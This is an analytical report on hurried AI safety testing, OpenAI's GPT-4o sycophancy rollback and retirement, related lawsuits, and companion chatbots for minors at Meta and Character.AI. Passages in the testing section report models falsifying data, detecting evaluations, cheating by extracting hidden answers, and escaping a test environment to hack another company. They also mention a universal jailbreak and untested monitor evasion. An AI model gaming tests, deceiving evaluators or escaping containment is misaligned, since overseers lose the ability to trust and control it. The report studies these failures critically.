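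Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said the model card might have been late and thin because Google hadn't finished its tests, or because it had finished them but was holding back the results until the full release. Google's statements suggest the second explanation, at least for its internal tests. A safety report earns no revenue and gives critics material, so a company rushing a launch has an obvious reason to postpone it. The late card is good evidence that Google put release ahead of disclosure, but not that it skipped tests.

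### Whether less time meant less testing

Some tests are automated, and a company can run thousands of questions in hours, or faster with more computers. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for these tests.

Other work depends on people and is hard to speed up. Testers have to build software that lets a model use tools, then read through what the model did and rerun the test when it fails for a trivial reason. If they find a serious fault, engineers have to fix it and someone has to test the fix. According to one person whose account Windows Central summarised, testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. A test lasting a week would presumably have missed them.

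A hurried test can show some of the things a model can do, but it tends not to show what the model can't do, which a company needs to know when deciding whether a release is safe. In 2024 METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better on METR's tasks than the best public models, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had similar doubts about o3, which it tested with only simple supporting software. In remarks quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR wrote that more effort would probably have raised the scores.

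The best evidence that OpenAI skipped some tests, rather than just rushing them, concerns fine-tuning. Testers give a model extra training in a dangerous subject, such as biology, to see how much it could help someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the *Financial Times* reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a small model released in early 2025, mentioned such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. OpenAI answered that no common standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. Lack of time may not have been the reason, since these tests also need expensive data and outside experts.

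The complaint that OpenAI tested checkpoints other than the released model is less serious. A former member of its technical staff called this "bad practice", while the company said the versions were "basically identical". For o3-mini, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a near-final checkpoint for red-teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched model for everything else. It judged that the later changes were too small to affect the conclusions. That is probably right in most cases, but late changes can matter. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users was also a change to an existing model.

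### Testing periods in 2026

The reports from 2024 and 2025 describe models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Outside testers now often get deeper access, but not reliably more time. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but it often recognised in its written reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The AI Security Institute was also short of time and did not complete its tests of how easily Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

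Testers can also run out of time after they find a fault. In April 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way to get past the model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

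METR had better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final model and its unedited reasoning, as well as a version without the usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR said the review had not altered its conclusions, but warned the public not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

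METR's main problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. More time would not have solved this. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

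The documents also still have gaps. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, its system card covered the standard version but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing power for each answer. OpenAI had said of an earlier Pro model that the existing card applied because the underlying model was the same. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists the company's cards with dates, but many of these are the dates of the latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, so it doesn't show that the first card came three weeks late.

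### Whether a missed fault caused harm

GPT-4o later caused problems, mostly through flattery and emotional dependence, and families have sued OpenAI over it. The tests that OpenAI compressed into one week looked for catastrophic risks, so another week of them would probably not have revealed that the model could be bad for lonely or distressed users. A less hurried launch might, however, have left time for other kinds of test.

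OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below the "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. No known catastrophe has shown that judgement to be wrong, but this is only mildly reassuring because criminals seldom disclose which model they used.

The clearest harm so far came during a test in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of OpenAI's internal test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal test answers (Fortune, 2026). METR had described GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating weeks earlier, so in that case OpenAI needed a more secure test environment more than a longer test.

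## GPT-4o: an update reversed in days and a retirement that took six months

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began to reverse it three days after the rollout finished. In August the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users protested and it restored the model to paying subscribers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o until February 2026. Because both episodes involved the same company and model, comparing them is a fairly good way to see what makes a withdrawal easy or hard.

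### How user ratings entered the training

Developers can change a chatbot's personality without building a new model. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in under a year, according to its review of the April episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers train the existing base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

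The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the frank answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours frankness. If user ratings have 40%, the frank answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training favours flattery once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter anyone.

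OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes, which included better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them whether or not they deserve it. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up on reading it may feel differently after acting on it.

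### Why OpenAI launched the update

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, so a chatbot that praised a terrible business idea would still pass.

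OpenAI next ran an A/B test of the new version, which staff called HH, on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The doubts came from people whose job was to talk to each new version and judge how it behaved, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". By OpenAI's account, some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language, and had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts conflict on whether anyone named the problem before the launch, but both say that the experts had doubts and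 that managers knew of them.

Managers then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. They launched it because the users in the trial had liked it, and a week later the company wrote that this was "the wrong call."

OpenAI's review therefore shows that the company gave user-preference data more weight than its testers' doubts. It may have done so for revenue, which is a reasonable inference because ChatGPT earned its money mainly from subscriptions, and someone who returns every day is presumably more likely to subscribe. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by then the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report that anyone brought up revenue when deciding on HH. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told them that OpenAI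 looks at whether users return because that shows the product is useful. OpenAI might also have trusted the preference data even if it had no rivals.

OpenAI trusted its A/B test results more than it should have. The measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had also trained the model partly to earn good ratings. A fault that users enjoyed was therefore likely to get through both training and testing.

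Averages also hide harm to a small minority. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, a trial with 100,000 users would include 70 such people. Even if a new version doubled that number, the average rating would hardly change.

OpenAI had another reason for caution. In March 2025, a month before the update, it and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the results of a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more, but it makes a rise in daily use poor evidence that users are better off.

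### Reversing the update

OpenAI started releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday managers had decided to act. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT follows in every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable.

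OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update before launch. These changes were sensible, and by making them the company in effect admitted that it had relied too little on testers' judgement.

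The rollback did not get rid of the problem. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The choice to keep GG is arguably better evidence of a trade-off between safety and a competitive product than the launch of HH, because by then the managers knew about the flaw. They also had decent reasons to keep it. The improvements were useful to many people, and the company may have expected to correct the flattery soon, but OpenAI's next default model, which flattered users less, did not arrive until August.

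Meanwhile some users were coming to harm. As early as March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway, but Altman conceded in writing that ChatGPT could pose serious problems for a tiny share of its users, people "in mentally fragile states".

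### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had by then been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. OpenAI's presenters evidently did not expect many people to mourn GPT-4o, since they had it write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

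By most accounts, GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but it presented the switch as an upgrade and did not tell users that it was withdrawing GPT-4o because the model was bad for some of them.

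Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days Altman acknowledged the complaints and restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

Commercial pressure probably played some part in this reversal. The users who got GPT-4o back were paying subscribers, who could cancel. The model had also been good for sales from the start. ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, according to estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that Wu cites. But OpenAI also had a decent reason to restore the model, since losing it overnight might have hurt people who had come to depend on it. Without cancellation figures from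 those few days, it is hard to say how much revenue OpenAI risked losing.

OpenAI then restricted the model without removing it. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o might therefore lose it in the conversations they wanted it for. The switching protected some vulnerable users, but it also became another source of complaints.

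The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for October. Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the message. He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. OpenAI may well have made enough progress to justify this, but its managers were under pressure to make the chatbot more appealing only two months after releasing a less flattering one.

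### What the protesters wrote

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University collected every public English-language post on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, leaving 1,482 after removing duplicates. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories from what users had written and sorted the posts into them.

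About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built GPT-4o into their work. One person called it "my partner in my creative business" and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27% expressed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated the model as a friend or companion. Some people had given it a name, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Around 6% of the posts expressed both. Most of the posts fell into none of the ten categories.

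Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into public protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among posts with strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used the language of rights. Grief and talk of friendship were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai infers that people objected to the way OpenAI made the change as well as to the loss itself.

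This is plausible, but the 51.6% comes from only 31 posts. Complaining that a change was forced is also very similar to demanding a say in it, so some connection between the two was almost bound to appear. The larger problem is that the 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, nearly four each, when ChatGPT had several hundred million users. Lai's study is therefore good evidence of why committed protesters objected, but it shows almost nothing about how many users agreed with them.

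Wu's study is broader, covering 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026, which Wu sorted using GPT-4o mini. Wu found that people also argued about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. Wu concludes that a newer version of a model does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who use it. The sample has the same bias, since people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

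Lai noticed that few protesters talked about moving to another company's chatbot. They thought of their companion as existing only on OpenAI's service, so they could not take it with them. Switching was therefore very hard, which should have reassured OpenAI that these customers would stay, but it also left them with no option except protest.

### The retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

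GPT-4o's 0.1% share of users was low partly because of OpenAI's own restrictions. OpenAI had restored the model only to subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. They also had to select it deliberately, knowing that ChatGPT might switch them to another model partway through. The share could still represent many people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 800,000, though fewer people use it on any given day. Even so, the vast majority had clearly moved to other models, and the retirement affected far fewer people than the removal in August had.

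OpenAI did not mention safety or the lawsuits it was facing in its announcement. Some employees did have safety in mind. Wu recounts that one member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as Roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon. But the announcement reads like an ordinary product retirement, and what happened to developers' access supports that reading.

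Reports differ on whether developers kept access to GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across OpenAI's models, says OpenAI ended this access in February 2026, while OpenAI's announcement said there were no changes for developers "at this time". Wu's more detailed account explains the difference. Developers could reach GPT-4o through the label chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to the version then running in ChatGPT, or through snapshots, which are fixed versions identified by date. OpenAI removed the label on 17 February, four days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but kept the snapshots, the latest of which dates from November 2024. The snapshots were still available when Wu wrote in August 2026.

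OpenAI continued to sell GPT-4o to software developers, but only a version that predates the 2025 updates that made it flatter users. A determined user could still talk to that older version through another program, but without ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to offer the newer version as a dated snapshot, but it had not done so. As a result, nobody outside the company can use the version that people had campaigned to keep.

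### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, about two weeks after GPT-4o's return. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he killed himself on 11 April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical information about a method. The HH update cannot have contributed to his death, because OpenAI released it two weeks later.

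Seven more suits followed on 6 November. Four concern deaths, including that of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed the model to create dependence, through features such as memory, flattery and displays of empathy, and that it failed to warn people of the danger.

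They also claim that OpenAI hurried the launch. Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that represents several of the plaintiffs, said that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before Google's Gemini. Its June complaint, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), also alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team. In *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, Arshad (2025) reported that the Raines' lawyers had promised to prove that the company rushed in order to make billions.

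An OpenAI representative confirmed the single week to *The Washington Post*. The claims that Altman overruled anyone and that fear of Gemini set the date are still only allegations. A hurried launch would also not fully explain the harm, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality repeatedly between May 2024 and April 2025. Brooks says that ChatGPT served him well as a "resource tool" for more than two years and then changed without warning, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, a later update probably did more damage than anything OpenAI missed before the launch.

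Evidence of hurried testing would help the plaintiffs prove negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. It matters less to the strict product liability claims, where they need to show, roughly, that a defective design or a missing warning caused the harm, however careful the company was.

OpenAI has mainly contested causation. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It pointed to chats in which he described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. According to an account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and said that its terms prohibit asking for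 advice about self-harm.

The earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious point for a jury to weigh, but they do not settle the matter, because a product can make an existing danger worse. The argument from the terms of use is weak. A 16-year-old in crisis is unlikely to have read them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which a person in distress may well have.

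The courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve cases together in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it. During the pause, plaintiffs could not ask the court to force the release of evidence, which delayed access to internal messages that could show how OpenAI chose its launch date.

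In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT for confirming his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate's suit is among the twelve in San Francisco, while his estate sued in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the federal case, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

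The number of suits is still growing, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described in October. The newest suits concern more than GPT-4o. Nine states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and the eight that sued in October also cite insufficient testing between releases. None of these cases is known to have reached trial.

| Case | Harm alleged | Latest known state, October 2026 |
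|---|---|---|
| Raine | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending in the San Francisco proceeding |
| Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Fox | Deaths of three men and a 17-year-old boy | Pending in the San Francisco proceeding |
| Madden, Brooks, Irwin | Delusions, in two cases with suicidal thoughts | Pending in the San Francisco proceeding |
| First County Bank, for Adams's estate | Killing by her son | Pending in the San Francisco proceeding |
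| DeCruise, Jacquez, Gray | Other harm linked to ChatGPT | Pending in the San Francisco proceeding |
| Soelberg's estate | Killing and suicide | Going ahead in federal court |
| Carrier | Failure to recognise a user in crisis | Pending in California |
| Gates, Works, Hill, Habib | Various, including the death of a 15-year-old | New; lawyers expect them to join the San Francisco proceeding |
| Florida and eight other states | Misleading claims about safety; harm to children | Pending in nine state courts |

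### Why the update was easier to withdraw

The HH update was in general use for about four days, so people had not built work around it or spent months confiding in it, and those who spoke up mostly wanted it gone. By August GPT-4o had been the default for fifteen months, and some users had written prompts to suit the way it responded or had come to regard it as a friend. Public complaints pushed OpenAI towards withdrawing the update but later towards keeping the model, although a tendency to please users was part of the trouble both times.

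OpenAI also had a substitute ready for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. The previous version was a month old, nearly as capable and already familiar to users, so the rollback did the company little harm beyond some embarrassment. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o but a poor substitute for people who wanted GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI spent much of the next six months making a better one by adding warmth to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 while trying not to bring back the flattery.

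A longer overlap in August might have avoided much of the protest, since users would have had time to adjust and OpenAI would have learned sooner what users missed. But an overlap also keeps the old model in use, and for those six months OpenAI offered subscribers a model that, by its own account, encouraged more unhealthy reliance than the replacement it already had.

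## Companion chatbots and minors at Meta and Character.AI

Some people grew attached to GPT-4o although OpenAI sold it as a general assistant, whereas companion chatbots are designed to encourage attachment. They play a friend, a lover or a fictional character for as long as the user wants to talk. Meta and the much smaller Character.AI both offered such chatbots to teenagers, then cut off their access between October 2025 and early 2026.

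Meta's decisions are better documented, because a lawsuit forced it to hand over internal messages. The messages indicate that managers overruled safety staff on at least one question, whether parents should be able to switch the chatbots off. They are much weaker evidence that the managers did so to increase chatbot use.

### Meta's rules for chats with children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors building and training the company's AI. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. A chatbot could also tell children they were attractive, and one example allowed it to praise the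 body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said the company's policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted it had enforced them inconsistently.

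Several departments had signed off on the passages, so it is hard to believe they were simply a mistake, though reviewers can approve a very long document without considering every example. Nobody has shown who wrote the passages or whether anyone discussed them. Meta declined to provide the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what replaced the deleted passages.

Meta had also received warnings. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the company's chatbots would take part in sexual role play with users of all ages, and that some played sexualised underage characters. After the Reuters report, Senator Markey's office wrote to Meta, urging it "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots. Common Sense Media rated Meta's companions unsafe for anyone under 18.

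### What Meta's executives decided in 2024

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta released its companion chatbots after the suit was filed, in early 2024, and the state later obtained employees' messages about them. These messages became public on 26 January 2026. The fullest account is a Reuters report, which DZRH News published as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

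In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters under the age of 18. Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it.

In February an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance and to block sexually "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers. But a summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations. In March another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. In the same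 exchange, employees discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. That is a fair point, and the headline that Zuckerberg "blocked curbs" is too simple, since Zuckerberg apparently supported some curbs and rejected others. But Stone's quoted reply did not address parental controls.

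Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. In the message about parental controls, an employee recounts what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The message is good evidence that safety staff asked for the controls and that someone senior refused. It is weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg said, and it includes no reason for the refusal.

The summary of the February meeting gives "general principles of choice and non-censorship" as a reason for the looser rules. Commercial motives could also have played a part. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it gains when people spend longer in its apps. The *Journal* reported, citing employees, that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits to make the chatbots more engaging and had complained of missing out on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the employees are right, fear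 of losing to rivals influenced the policy, but this evidence comes from anonymous sources, not the published messages.

Some executives thought looser rules were bad for business, so the dispute was not only between safety and profit. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash.

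### Suspending the characters for teenagers

Meta announced parental controls on 17 October 2025, about nineteen months after the employee's message about them. Mosseri and Wang (2025) explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to block some or all of Meta's AI characters. Fortune (2025) noted that parents would not be able to switch off Meta's general AI assistant or read full conversations. Meta planned to introduce the controls early in 2026.

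On 23 January 2026 Meta instead announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. The suspension covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant. Meta did not give a date for restoring access to the characters.

Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said the company was developing a new version of the characters and did not want to build the controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. That explains why Meta abandoned controls for the old version, but not why it stopped teenagers from using that version in the meantime, after letting them use it for months without the controls. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that Meta made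 the announcement quietly, in an update to its October post, days before the New Mexico trial. The internal messages became public the following Monday. The timing suggests the trial had some influence on the decision, though no known document confirms it.

Meta has also tested at least one chatbot for these dangers. During the trial, Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The product was still unreleased, so the tests found the problem before the public could use it.

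In July 2026 Meta introduced alerts for parents when their children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI assistant (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it began letting parents see which topics their children raised in the separate Meta AI app, but still not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). These tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict use (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*).

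### The New Mexico judgment

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that belong to everyone. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems.

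Chatbots were a small part of the case. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an expert's testimony that adults and teenagers can misuse the chatbots for sexualised interactions. Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as intended, because the company had presented evidence that teenagers often got around its other safeguards. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. His findings on chatbots do not establish what Zuckerberg decided in 2024.

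Elsewhere in the judgment, concern about competition limited what Biedscheid would order. He refused to demand much stricter age checks partly because they would apply only to Meta and would probably drive users to other platforms. He gave a similar reason for leaving features such as infinite scrolling alone, along with concerns about free speech and federal law. He did not apply this reasoning to the chatbots, perhaps because Meta could hardly argue that it needed romantic chats with children to compete. But the chatbot order depends on knowing who is under 18, so weak age checks will make it harder to carry out.

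Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. The obligations last five years, but an appeal pauses that period if Meta posts a bond.

Later in August, Meta reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, worth about $18 billion over ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists protections such as time limits and changes to notifications and feeds, but none for chatbots. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. This gives the states a large financial reason to press Meta's rivals to do so, which could reduce the competitive disadvantage of acting first.

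### Character.AI's business and the lawsuits against it

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, which had been reluctant to release the chatbot they had worked on. Shazeer later said in an interview that he wanted to "push this technology ahead fast" and not wait until all its problems were solved. He was unusually frank about his priorities, but he was talking about the technology in general, not the risk to children.

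Character.AI's app lets people create characters and chat with characters made by others. The company earns money from advertising and a subscription of about $10 a month. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that Character.AI marketed the product as "AI that feels alive". Unlike Meta, the company had no other large business to rely on if people stopped chatting.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February at the age of 14, after months of intense and sometimes sexual conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and keep children talking, without adequate safeguards or warnings. Other families also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from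 Colorado who had also died by suicide. In a Texas case, parents alleged that a chatbot had suggested to their 17-year-old son that killing them was an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

Character.AI said it cared about users' safety, and pointed to a separate model for teenagers and other protections that it had added after Garcia sued. It also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

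In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The families therefore never proved their allegations at trial, and the public did not get a collection of internal messages like the one from New Mexico. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

### Ending open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It immediately limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. Some of the heaviest users received a short grace period, according to Particle.news. The company gave teenagers nearly four weeks to adjust, whereas OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from most accounts in a day.

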